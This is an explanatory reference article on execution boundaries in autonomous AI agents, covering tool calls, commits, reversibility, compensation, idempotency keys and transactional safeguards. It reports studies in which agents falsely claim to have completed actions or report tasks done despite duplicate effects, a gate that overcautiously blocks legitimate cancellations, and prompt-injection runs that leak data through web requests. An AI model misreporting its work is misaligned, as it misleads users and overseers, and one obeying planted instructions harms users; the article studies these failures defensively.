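# Execution boundaries in autonomous systems: where a proposed action becomes a real-world effect

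## How a proposal becomes an effect

The execution boundary of an autonomous system is the last point at which a component can refuse a proposed action before it has an effect outside the system. This boundary matters because the component that proposes an action is separate from those that execute it. An AI model may propose sending a payment or opening a valve, but a bank's server, a cloud platform, an industrial controller or a motor carries out the action. The last chance to prevent or undo the effect sometimes passes at the same moment as the last chance to refuse the action, but often at a different one.

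Until recently, AI systems usually ranked, predicted and recommended, and a human still had to trigger any action, as Springer Nature Communities' *When the Machine Starts to Act* describes. An agent is an AI system that can trigger actions itself, by running code, calling services or moving machinery. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US government's standards agency, describes an agent system as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools. The notice covers only agents that can affect external state, meaning they can make persistent changes outside the agent system itself. NIST also asks respondents how far anyone has got with undoing unwanted agent actions in practice, so it evidently regarded this as an open question in January 2026.

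According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model in an agent "never runs anything on its own". It emits a tool call, a structured request containing a tool's name and arguments. Usually the developer's application reads the arguments, runs the operation (such as a database query or a file write) and sends the result back to the model, which then either asks for another tool or finishes. For a few tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic's servers run the operation, and the developer usually sees the call only after it has finished. Where someone can refuse a call therefore depends on whose computer runs the tool.

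Three more terms come up on nearly every path. An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program accepts from others. A credential is the password, key or token that the receiving program checks to confirm that the caller may make the request. The software that runs the tool typically holds the credential, and the model doesn't need access to it. An actuator is a device that turns a signal into physical change, such as a lock or a motor. *Computation Is Not Authority* (Das, 2026) lists actuator signals, payments, file changes and browser actions as things a tool call can turn into.

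### One request, two actions

Suppose an employee of an online shop instructs its agent to "tell the customer the order is cancelled". Unless someone has already cancelled the order, this one instruction requires two actions, changing the order record and messaging the customer, and either can happen without the other.

*$\tau$-bench* (2024), a widely used test of customer-service agents, supplies realistic rules for the shop. An order is pending, processed, delivered or cancelled, and an agent may cancel it only while it is pending, after the user has confirmed the order number and a reason. Its successor, *$\tau^2$-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), keeps this retail setting, with a database of 500 users and 1,000 orders, seven tools that write to the database and six that only read it. Under such rules, the two actions pass through the same stages.

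| Stage | Cancelling the order | Telling the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Implied by the instruction | Stated in the instruction |
| Plan | Look up the order, then cancel it | Write once the cancellation has gone through |
| Tool call | Cancellation tool, with order number and reason | Email tool, with address and text |
| Fully specified action | This order, this reason, this refund to this card | This address, this subject, this body |
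| Permission check | Is the order still pending? Has the user confirmed? | Is this the right customer? Does the record agree? |
| Dispatch | The request leaves for the order system | The message leaves for the recipient's mail server |
| Commit | The order's status becomes "cancelled" | The mail server accepts the message |
| Consequence | No parcel comes; a refund does | The customer stops waiting and perhaps buys elsewhere |

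A tool call and the message telling the user about it most easily get out of order in the agent's plan. A version of the retail policy reprinted in *ReIn* (2026) is meant to prevent this. The agent must list the details of a cancellation and get an explicit yes, may make only one tool call at a time, and may not write to the user in the same step as a tool call. If the agent obeys, it sees the result of the cancellation before it sends any further message.

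Agents sometimes claim to have completed actions that never took place. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) examined 9,876 recorded runs of the successor test by models from eight families. In retail, 895 of 4,029 runs failed, and in 47% of those failures, or about one in ten of all retail runs, the agent's closing message falsely claimed a completed action. In telecom, the share was 3% of failures. The simulated customer there can operate and inspect a phone, and Advani suggests that this independent check suppresses false claims, but concedes that one such setting cannot isolate the cause. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026 and have since been superseded, so the rates may well be different now.

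Voice agents show the same fault, though less often and under a stricter count. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) reports at least 27 explicit mismatches between what an agent said and what it did, among 1,290 explanations of failed test criteria and across ten of the eleven agents. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending card replacement and ordered a new one, but the log contains only one replacement request and no cancellation.

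### From a tool call to a commit

Wu, Zhang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, hold that an action is ready for a final decision only when the proposal identifies who acts, the operation, its target and parameters, the declared effects and the authority it relies on. Every parameter that bears on the decision must have exactly one value. A plan does not meet this standard, nor does a tool call whose recipient will be chosen in a later step. If the recipient changes after approval, they consider it a different action that needs a new decision. In the table, "fully specified action" means an action that meets this standard.

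The standard is easy to meet for an email. A worked trace in *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) reduces an email to four fields: the tool, recipient, subject and body. The standard is harder to meet for the cancellation. Under the shop's policy, the order's total is refunded to the original payment method. If the cancellation tool takes only an order number and a reason, the shop's software fills in the amount and the card afterwards. A permission check that reads only the tool call would therefore approve a refund without checking its amount or destination.

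Several parties can perform the check. The specification of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a common standard for connecting models to tools, recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and it prescribes no particular way for the human to do so. The application can apply its own rules before passing the call on. The order system can also refuse the call, which matters because the warehouse may change the status from "pending" to "processed" just after the agent reads it. If the pending-only rule exists only in the agent's instructions, nothing outside the agent enforces it.

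Researchers disagree about what to call the next two stages. *Cordon* (2026) counts an external effect as committed once the agent's software dispatches it to a service, a user or an API. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) also draws its line just before delivery, defining an "intended action" as one that an agent has produced but that has not yet reached the tool or program that would execute it. This is sensible for someone building software on the agent's side, since that software cannot recall a request after sending it. But the order system may still reject the request. Here, "commit" therefore means the step at which the receiving system makes the change permanent, and "dispatch" means only that the request has been sent.

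People may not feel the effect of an action until well after the commit. Under the retail rules, a refund to a gift card is immediate, while one to a credit card or PayPal account takes five to seven business days. If an agent tells a customer it cancelled an order when it didn't, the customer could wait a week before having any reason to suspect the error.

### What the definition covers

Wu and colleagues define an execution boundary as the "last scoped mediation point" where a refusal can still stop a proposed action from having an effect that matters outside the system. "Mediation" means that a component stands between the proposal and the effect and can block the action. Even a complete log does not qualify, because it only records the action.

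The word "scoped" limits the definition to declared kinds of action and declared paths. Suppose the shop installs a gate, a component that allows, refuses or holds actions. The shop declares one kind of action, cancellations, and one path, the agent's cancellation tool. Every cancellation through that tool now meets a real boundary. An email announcing a cancellation that never happened does not, because messages are outside the declared kinds. A cancellation by an old maintenance script with its own database password does not either, because the script is outside the declared paths. Wu and colleagues say that whether every path to an effect crosses the boundary depends on the particular installation, and that their specification cannot guarantee it. They also disclaim any guarantee that the action matches what the human meant, that the evidence behind the decision is true, or that the outcome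 is correct.

Fatmi goes further and calls the boundary "non-bypassable". The evidence is a test on a single workstation, using an executor built to reject any action without the gate's signed permission. Fatmi defines coverage as one minus the share of execution attempts that ran without valid permission, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation, attributing the gap to injected faults and deliberately malformed requests. This seems slightly inconsistent with the same paper's report that none of 10,000 direct calls to a tool got through. The figure also describes only that executor. It doesn't cover things like the shop's maintenance script, which the owner of a real system has to look for.

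### Where the point of no return falls

The point of no return is the moment after which nobody can prevent or undo the effect. It depends on the world and the receiving system, whereas the execution boundary depends on who can refuse the action, so either can come first.

A sent email takes effect and becomes irrevocable at the same moment. *RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the standard for mail transfer between servers, places that moment when the receiving server answers "250 OK" to the message data and so accepts responsibility for delivering or relaying the message. The server can reject the message until then, but the sender cannot recall it afterwards, though the receiving side may still discard it as hostile. Strictly, the recipient's server holds the last veto. A shop's last chance to stop its own agent comes slightly earlier, just before dispatch.

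Gmail's "Undo" button delays the real sending of a message rather than reversing it. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists cancellation periods of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, during which the screen already reads "Message sent". According to University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*, there is no other way to recall the message once the period has passed. The delay therefore moves both the execution boundary and the point of no return later by the length of the cancellation period.

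When a deletion has a grace period, the execution boundary comes before the point of no return. Once the platform has accepted the request, it can no longer refuse it, but it keeps the data for a set time in case the owner wants it back. The point of no return is the end of this recovery window. The shop's cancellation may also have a recovery window, though one with no fixed length. Staff could perhaps re-enter the order an hour later, unless another customer has bought the last item. Decades before there were agents, the database researcher Jim Gray was sorting actions by whether they could be taken back at all.

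In a moving vehicle, a collision can become unavoidable before it happens. The vehicle's computer sends new commands to the motor and brakes many times a second, and a gate at the actuator could refuse any of them. But once an obstacle is closer than the vehicle's stopping distance, refusing a command no longer helps. A check that considers only whether the next command is acceptable can therefore work correctly and still be too late, so a useful check has to anticipate harm while the vehicle can still stop.

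### A recent name

Most of the people who use "execution boundary" in this sense build products that operate at that boundary. Wu and colleagues work for a security company in Chengdu, and Fatmi works for Faramesh Labs, which calls the checkpoint the "Action Authorization Boundary". Schrock (2026), who wrote *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects*, is at a company named EMILIA Protocol. Schrock's text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the internet's main standards body and that the body does not endorse. Das, an independent inventor, prefers the term "Finality Sink" for the first boundary at which an action can become externally effective. Wu's definition, which uses "last" instead of "first", describes nearly the same point from the other side.

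Claims that the layer is new call for caution, though this doesn't make the idea wrong. Fatmi argues that existing identity systems, logs and protocols cannot supply such a boundary. Wu and colleagues, however, concede that existing policy languages, runtime monitors and permission tokens could implement everything they ask for, and describe their contribution as a common contract that joins these parts. The concession seems right, because older fields have been building similar things under other names. Computer security has the reference monitor, a component that must check every relevant access, resist tampering and stay small enough to analyse. Cloud platforms have admission control, which vets a change before the platform stores it, and industrial plants have interlocks, which block a machine from moving while some condition is unsafe. Payment law has a related concept, settlement finality,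 but it defines when a transfer can no longer be unwound rather than who could refuse it beforehand.

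## What makes an action impossible to take back

Gray started from the problem that a crash halfway through a booking can leave only some of the changes to a database made. The standard remedy is the transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect (the transaction commits) or are all undone (it aborts). To abort, the system has to undo whatever it has already done. Gray's 1981 paper *The Transaction Concept* sorts actions by whether the system can undo them.

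### Unprotected, protected and real actions

An unprotected action, such as writing to a temporary file, needs no undoing because nothing depends on the result. A protected action, such as an ordinary database update, can be undone and must be if the transaction aborts, so the system keeps a log of old and new values. A real action cannot be undone once it has happened. Gray's examples include operating cash dispensers and airplane wings. Gray explained logs with the story of Theseus, who killed the Minotaur and followed a string back out of the Labyrinth. Following the string undid his walk in but not the killing, because the Minotaur "was not a protected object".

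Gray's solution for real actions was to postpone them. While a withdrawal is in progress, the system only records that it has to dispense cash, and it operates the dispenser as part of completing the commit. If the transaction aborts before then, there is nothing to take back. Each postponed action has its own number, so that a system restarting after a crash doesn't pay out twice. Some agent software works similarly. Atomix, for example, gates irreversible effects, according to *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026).

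Gray also counted commitment itself as a real action, apparently because it lets others see the changed record. Until the commit, the system hides a transaction's changes from all other transactions, so it can erase them before anyone has relied on them. After the commit, a second transaction may read the new value, act on it and commit as well. The record itself is still easy to change back, but undoing the first transaction would then mean undoing the second.

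An agent often cannot abort an action because its tools commit changes immediately. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested a tool that lets agents update a small database. The tool committed each update before returning a result, so there was no open transaction for a later rollback command to undo.

### Compensation and what it leaves behind

After a transaction commits, it can only be corrected by another transaction. In Gray's example, an employer who has underpaid someone pays the missing sum, and both payments stay on record. Gray compared such compensating transactions to bookkeeping, in which bookkeepers never erase a wrong entry but add a correcting one.

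Compensation becomes harder when several organisations are involved. In Gray's example, a travel agent books flights, a car and a hotel for a customer who thinks of the trip as one purchase. Each booking commits separately at its own company, so if the customer cancels the trip, the agent has to cancel each booking. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) named this arrangement a saga, which is a long transaction split into a sequence of shorter ones, between which other transactions may run. The database system guarantees that either the whole sequence completes, or compensating transactions amend the part that did.

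Amending is weaker than restoring. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) shows this with an airline example. A flight has 100 seats, of which 95 are reserved. One customer books the last five, so the system rejects a second customer who wants three. Then the first customer cancels. The number of reserved seats returns to 95, but the second customer still has no booking, and would have had one if the first had never booked the extra seats. The paper calls this outcome "intuitively acceptable", which is probably right for an airline.

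For some real actions, compensation is close to absurd. Lindsay, in *Jim Gray at IBM* (2008), suggests that the compensation for firing a missile could be "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". This corrects the inventory but doesn't restore the target. Korth and colleagues exclude such actions from their theory, giving missiles and dispensed cash as examples.

A compensation can also fail. Korth and colleagues require that a compensation always finish once it has started, which is reasonable for a database that controls both the original change and its reversal. An agent cancelling a hotel room doesn't have that control. The cancellation is a separate operation with its own permissions and ways of failing, and the hotel may refuse it.

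Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, added compensation to existing agent software. Their extension logs every tool call. When a call fails, the extension retries it, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally works backwards through the log, running the opposite of each completed call. If an agent has booked a flight and then a hotel but can't get a car, the extension cancels the hotel and then the flight. In the published pseudocode, however, a failed cancellation ends the rollback and sends the user an error report. If the hotel refuses to cancel, the flight stays booked until someone reads the report. Gray's last resort was similar, a message to a human reading "Help, I can't handle this".

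More worryingly, when the extension finds no opposite for a tool, it assumes that the tool has no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The assumption is correct for a tool that only reads data but wrong for one that wipes a disk, which has no opposite either. Waghmare and Sufi take the safer default of treating a call as irreversible if they can't classify it.

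### Degrees of reversibility

Several recent schemes extend Gray's classes to agents. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that someone can compensate for, and those that are irreversible. They argue that how hard it is to change course depends on which actions an agent has already taken, and that a better planner can't make it easier afterwards because it "cannot unsend an email that has already been delivered".

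The schemes classify that email differently, though. Zhai and colleagues class it as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction, and *Task-State Governance* (2026) does the same for a mistaken notification. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message, because its readers may still know what it contained. The right classification depends on the content, since a correction may fully repair a wrong meeting time but does little for a leaked medical record.

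According to Waghmare and Sufi, exact restoration has three requirements:

- Someone has saved the earlier state in full.
- Whoever wants to restore it already has the authority to do so, without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it.

Whether a copy survives can depend on small details. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the browser tab and reopened it. Unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, though the test set-ups also differed in other ways. Text in a rich editor did not come back in any of the three browsers. Labelling the action "close tab" as "reversible" would therefore be correct for only some drafts.

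An action can become harder to undo as time passes, because people keep working on what it changed. In another experiment, an agent edited a file and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit, but it also erased the colleague's work in all four test files. Merging the versions instead kept the colleague's paragraph, but when both edits fell on the same line, this method left the file unchanged. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row someone had since added to it. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so comparing the two states would not have revealed the loss.

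Recovering from an action can have a small, known cost, like a cancellation fee, or an open-ended one. Waghmare and Sufi call an action "compensable" only if that cost is bounded and knowable, and "hard to recover" if recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that effects on other people's systems often can't be literally undone, because the agent doesn't own what it changed. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offer any rollback mechanism.

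Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, turn these degrees into a number. POLAR is a gate that looks, before each tool call that would change something, for a sequence of calls that would reverse it. A human curator has listed in advance which tools reverse which others, and how confident the curator is in each entry, as a weight $w$ of at most 1. A step with an exact inverse scores $w$. If the inverse works only under some condition, the step scores $w$ when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. A step with only a compensation scores

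$$w \cdot (1 - w_{\text{loss}}),$$

where $w_{\text{loss}}$ stands for what the compensation fails to recover, such as a fee. Steps that use something up for good, or that have effects outside the system, score 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the gate refuses any call below 0.80. With $w = 1$, a loss of 0.15 gives a score of 0.85 and the call goes ahead, while a loss of 0.25 gives 0.75 and the gate refuses it.

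Kang and colleagues tested the gate with six mostly small models on the retail, airline and telecom tasks of $\tau^2$-Bench. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models improved on airline tasks, but five got worse in retail. There the gate often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations of pending orders because it classed them as having outside effects, although customers may legitimately want them. It is also unclear whether the scoring helps. In a follow-up test on airline tasks, a version of the gate given no usable inverses, which therefore blocked nearly every change, improved one model's score by 0.087, against 0.080 for the full version. The benefit may therefore come from weak models making fewer changes.

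### The recovery window as an inequality

A POLAR score also takes no account of how long people need to notice a mistake. An action that someone could reverse for an hour is irreversible in practice if nobody looks until the next day. Harm from an action that has gone ahead is avoidable only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < W,$$

where $W$ is the recovery window and the three times are how long people or software take to notice the mistake, decide what to do, and stop or reverse the action. The clock starts when the window opens. This inequality is this reference's own device for comparing different kinds of action, and not an established result.

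An agent might send an email at the start of a run, with Gmail's longest cancellation period, so $W$ is 30 seconds. The user looks at the screen only when the agent stops working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of the wait. A typical turn of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, lasts about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. At that pace, the window closes before the user looks. If the user then needs 10 seconds to decide and 5 to click "Undo", the total is 60 seconds. In early January 2026, the longest 0.1% of these turns lasted over 45 minutes. These times are for programming, so an agent that handles mail may be faster or slower.

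Suppose an agent deletes a shop's customer database at six on a Friday evening, and the platform keeps deleted data for seven days. Staff notice at eight on Monday morning, 62 hours later. They take 3 hours to decide what to do and 5 to restore the data, so the database is back after 70 hours, well within the seven days. But if the database held old invoices that nobody opened for 20 days, the platform would have discarded them before anyone noticed the deletion.

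Satisfying the inequality is necessary but doesn't guarantee a good outcome. In the Friday example, the shop gets its data back, but only after 70 hours without it. False reports of completed actions, like those Advani found, lengthen the time to notice. When $W$ is zero, as for an email sent without a cancellation period, no reaction is fast enough, so the only protection is to refuse the action.

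### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's February 2026 study also provides one of the few estimates of how often working agents take irreversible actions. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which thousands of customers use to run agents on its Claude models, and had Claude classify each call from its context. Claude judged only 0.8% of the actions irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About safeguards, the study reports that 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval, and that 73% of the calls appeared to involve a human in some way.

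All three figures are based on a model's judgements. For privacy reasons, Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand, though it checked the method against internal data where possible. In those checks, Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures as upper bounds on human oversight. The figures may also understate oversight, because a customer may review actions at a later stage that isn't visible in the API traffic. Some of the calls were probably tests or simulations. The sample covers one provider's traffic from late 2025 to early 2026, and nearly half of it was software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files repeatedly.

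Claude also judged each call separately, which could hide some irreversible effects. An agent that has just read a private file can leak it by requesting a web page, because the address can contain data. Zhai and colleagues nevertheless list fetching a web page among actions that change nothing. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs in which attackers had planted instructions for the agent, and in 29 of them they could link the attack's success to a particular action. A gate that asked for approval before every write would have stopped that action in 18 of the 29 runs. A gate that also tracked whether the agent had read any data, and treated later web requests as possible leaks, would have stopped it in all 29.

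Taken at face value, a rate of 0.8% means that an agent making 1,000 calls takes about eight irreversible actions. If the calls were independent, the chance of at least one irreversible action would be about 55% over 100 calls and more than 99.9% over 1,000 calls ($1 - 0.992^{1000}$).

Few agents are likely to take irreversible actions at the average rate. Suppose that 49 agents out of 50 only edit code under version control and never do anything irreversible, while the fiftieth answers customers' emails and 40% of its calls send a message that can't be taken back. If they all make the same number of calls, the average rate is 0.8%, which is far below the email agent's rate and above everyone else's. The owner of a particular agent therefore learns little from the average and would do better to count that agent's own irreversible calls.

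The share is much higher when counting tools instead of calls. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools that agents can use and labelled 115 of them, or 21.5%, irreversible. The share is higher probably largely because agents read far more often than they delete or publish, though the two studies also define "irreversible" differently. The labels are also drafts, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the catalogue, while 67 of the rest were more severe. Zhai and colleagues overlook the difference between tools and calls when they derive the expected number of costly actions in a run from the share of costly tools, which works only if an agent uses all its tools about equally often.

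Anthropic's published figures don't show how many calls were both irreversible and made with no human involved. If irreversible calls lacked human involvement at the same 27% rate as calls overall, the share would be about 0.2% of all calls, or two in every 1,000. The true share could be smaller if developers put approval steps exactly where the irreversible actions are, or larger if they automate routine emails completely. The percentages also don't measure severity, so an unwanted email to one customer counts the same as the permanent loss of a company's records.

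## Software calls and uncertain outcomes

When an agent calls a remote service, the server usually commits the action before it sends a reply. Suppose the shop's agent charges a customer $40 through a payment company's API. The agent's software sends the request and starts a timer. The server checks the credential, commits the charge to its database, and then sends back a confirmation. If the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, which is called a lost acknowledgement, the customer has paid but the agent's software records only a timeout.

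The software would get the same timeout if the request had never reached the server. Some servers also accept a request and run it later, perhaps after the caller has stopped waiting, so a timeout doesn't mean the request was refused. The shop had its last chance to stop the charge before it sent the request, and for a while nobody at the shop knows whether the charge went through.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) reproduces such cases in a simulation of six services, including billing, email and software deployment. Five of them show why no single reaction to a timeout is always right.

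| What happened to the request | What the agent sees | How to get exactly one effect |
|---|---|---|
| It never ran | Timeout | Check, then resend |
| It ran, but the reply got lost | Timeout | Check, then leave it alone |
| It is still on its way and will run later | Timeout | Resend with the same idempotency key, or wait and ask a human |
| Half of a batch ran | Timeout | Check, then resend only the missing rows |
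| The network delivered it twice | Success | Attach a key to the first request |

### Retries and idempotency keys

If the first charge went through despite the timeout, retrying the request makes the customer pay $80 in total, because the server processes the second request as a new purchase.

An idempotency key prevents this. It is a label for one intended action, which the caller attaches to the first request and to every retry. The server stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of charging the card a second time. Li's billing service follows the rules of the payment company Stripe and returns an error if a repeated key comes with different parameters, so nobody can reuse the key of a $40 charge for a $400 one. This protection depends on the server, because a server that ignores the key will still charge twice.

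Many client libraries resend failed requests automatically, often without any signal to the model. When Li simulated such a library with up to three retries, the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The duplicates occurred before any error reached the model. A gate placed above such a library would approve one charge but could let through as many as four requests.

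### Checking before a retry

If a service accepts no keys, software can at least check for the effect before trying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a wrapper that does this. After an ambiguous error, the wrapper pauses and reads the state of the outside system. It reports success if it finds the effect; otherwise it retries, attaching a key in case the service supports one.

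The paper calls a tool failure "non-atomic" when the tool's reply doesn't match what the tool did. The simulation injected four kinds: timeouts after dispatch, changes that are slow to become visible, operations that only partly succeed, and conflicts with someone else's change. In one task, an agent running on a small Gemini model had to create a customer record, mark it active and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, where 35% of calls timed out, the agent caused duplicates in 72% of its 25 runs without the wrapper and in 20% of its runs with it. Task success rose from 64% to 100% with the wrapper. In a second task, recording an invoice, duplicates fell from 76% to 20%.

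The comparison overstates the wrapper's advantage, though. The unwrapped agent's 72% was measured with a prompt that told it to retry directly, without checking and without keys. The 100% also includes runs with duplicates, because the published success condition covers the customer's status and activation date but not the number of messages. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues call the drop in duplicates significant in every setting, but in two of the six their p-values are slightly above 0.05.

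The most useful result may be from a smaller test at the medium fault level. A version that checked but never retried reached about 80% success with 20% duplicates, while the full wrapper reached 72% success with 28% duplicates. That difference may well be due to chance. But the version that retried without checking reached only 58% success with 42% duplicates, so most of the benefit seems to come from checking.

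### Requests that arrive late

Checking fails when the original request is still on its way. Li proves that no software relying on checking alone can avoid this. Suppose a request times out at noon, and the software is designed to finish the job within five minutes if the request was lost. It must then resend by 12:05. Now suppose the original request isn't lost but will run at 12:10. The software's checks find nothing, just as they would if it were lost, so the software resends by 12:05 in this case too. The original then runs at 12:10, and the job is done twice.

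In general, let $T$ be the time within which the software finishes the job if the request never ran, $\delta$ the delay before the original request runs, and $\lambda$ the time a change takes to show up in reads. Software that relies on checks will cause a duplicate whenever

$$\delta > T + \lambda.$$

Without keys, the software can resolve the uncertainty only if the delay has a known upper limit $\Delta$. It can then wait for $\Delta + \lambda$ and check once. Few services publish such a limit.

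Li ran nine models from five companies through variations of this problem in 25,930 episodes. The six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, nearly always checked before retrying, and duplicated only 0.5% of actions whose reply got lost. They duplicated the action in 56% of episodes when the request was late, and in 74% when the network had delivered it twice. Duplicates are probably more common in everyday use, because each task in the study ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could have resolved.

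Waiting helped only when the delay was short and predictable. If late requests always ran after 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking produced exactly one effect in 99% of episodes. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting up to an hour did so in only 84%, and an average episode took 50 simulated minutes.

Having no way to check whether an action had taken effect was safer than having an unreliable way. The strongest models duplicated 13% of the actions they couldn't look up, against roughly 30% of those they could. When they couldn't look up an action, they usually asked the human operator, but when they could, they tended to trust a lookup that returned nothing. The operator was simulated, always knew the truth and answered within 15 minutes. Most real operators would do worse. A protective layer that was supposed to check before any retry made one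 model, GPT-6 Sol, perform worse. The model consulted the operator less often, and its duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

Keys helped far more than waiting. In the original set-up, only two of the eleven operations that are unsafe to repeat accepted a key, and Li suspects that many real services accept keys for an even smaller share. When Li changed the services so that all eleven accepted one, agents attached keys in 98% of the episodes with faults, without being told to, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Agents retried late requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry, such as by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

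Software is therefore better suited than the model to creating the key and keeping it fixed, though it can also get this wrong. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute the key from the agent, the type of action, its contents and a time slot. If the model itself repeats a call in the next time slot, the key changes and no longer prevents a duplicate. Two genuine, identical orders in the same slot would get the same key, so the server would ignore the second.

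Duplicates are also hard to notice from the agent's final report, as were the false claims that Advani found. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain.

### What the receiving service has to guarantee

Even a correct key protects a retry only as long as the server stores the key. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, from October 2026, sets out which service guarantees make each next step safe. The caller also needs to know how late an accepted request can still run, and whether a query shows the current state or the outcome of a particular attempt. A query can correctly show no charge while the charge is still in the queue.

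The caller also needs to know when the service checks permission. Withdrawing the agent's permission will stop a waiting request if the service checks at the commit, but not if it checks only when it accepts the request. Cancelling the request can time out too, which leaves the caller with two actions whose outcomes are uncertain.

The study's recovery software keeps a list of every situation that fits the evidence so far. It blocks any action that would add a violation, such as a second charge, in even one of those situations, however unlikely. A planner then recommends one of the remaining actions. A completion is certified if the goal holds in every situation still on the list, even after all pending requests have run. In 58 paired tests, two small open-weight models reached 30 certified completions with the planner's advice and 9 with the same evidence but no advice.

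It is unclear how much of this gain comes from planning. In a separate comparison without language models, simple fixed rules completed 28 of 37 cases, the same number as the planner. The models never received advice based on those rules, so any sensible recommendation might have helped them. The software also started with a full list of possible outcomes and delays, which a real caller facing a timeout doesn't have.

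### Atomix: holding effects until a task is settled

Keys stop a single action from happening twice, but they don't help when a longer task fails halfway. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, describe software that groups an agent's actions into a transaction and decides at the end whether they all become final. Each tool gets an adapter, a small piece of code through which every call to that tool passes. The orchestrator, the program that runs the agents, decides where a transaction begins and ends. A transaction then goes through four steps:

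1. While the agent works, the adapters record which resources each call reads or changes. Reversible effects on outside services happen at once, while irreversible ones wait in the adapter.
2. After all calls have returned, the orchestrator seals the transaction. If a further read or effect turns up later, Atomix aborts the transaction.
3. Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive.
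4. It then either commits, which releases the waiting effects and accepts the others as final, or aborts, which discards the waiting effects and compensates for the others where possible.

The third step needs an order of events. Atomix numbers the work in sequence and calls these numbers epochs. Each resource $r$ has a frontier, a number that can only go up. The orchestrator may raise the frontier of $r$ to $e$ only after every transaction with an epoch below $e$ that touches $r$ has finished. A transaction $T$ can commit only when

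$$\text{frontier}(r) \ge e(T) \quad \text{for every resource } r \text{ that } T \text{ touches},$$

where $e(T)$ is the highest epoch among its recorded reads and effects. Because the frontier depends only on lower epochs, a transaction never has to wait for itself.

Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails the customer a confirmation. The reservations run immediately and return real confirmations. The adapter holds the email and reports it to the agent as queued.

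Suppose this is transaction 7, and another agent's transaction 5 is still changing the same customer's hotel reservation. The hotel's frontier is at 5, which is below 7, so the email waits. Once transaction 5 has finished and no transaction 6 can still touch the reservation, the orchestrator raises the frontier to 7. Atomix then checks whether transaction 5 changed anything that transaction 7 had read. If so, transaction 7 aborts and restarts with the new data. Otherwise, transaction 7 commits and the email goes out. If one of the reservations had failed, Atomix would have cancelled the others in reverse order, perhaps at the cost of a hotel fee, and discarded the email.

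Atomix holds back the irreversible step, as in Gray's method for cash dispensers, and adds a wait for other agents' earlier work. It moves the execution boundary only for the email, since the airline and the hotel receive their requests immediately and may act on them before the transaction commits. It also can't hold back an action whose result the agent needs to continue. If the agent has to wait for the customer's answer, for example, it must send the email before the transaction commits.

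#### Results

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on the retail tasks of $\tau$-bench, using the older model GPT-4.1 and a 30% chance of a fault on each call. They counted a success as clean only if the task left no stray or duplicate effects. Atomix had clean successes in 17 of 30 tasks, or 57%. Checkpoint replay, which restores the workflow's saved state and reruns it, reached 53%, a statistical tie. The six other methods scored between 0% and 7%. GPT-4.1 completed only 6 of 10 tasks without any faults, so the faults probably reduced Atomix's success rate very little.

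Atomix's advantage shrinks when faults come in bursts. In a test with a lower overall fault rate and faults in groups of three, Atomix reached 67%, but an agent with no protection reached 60%.

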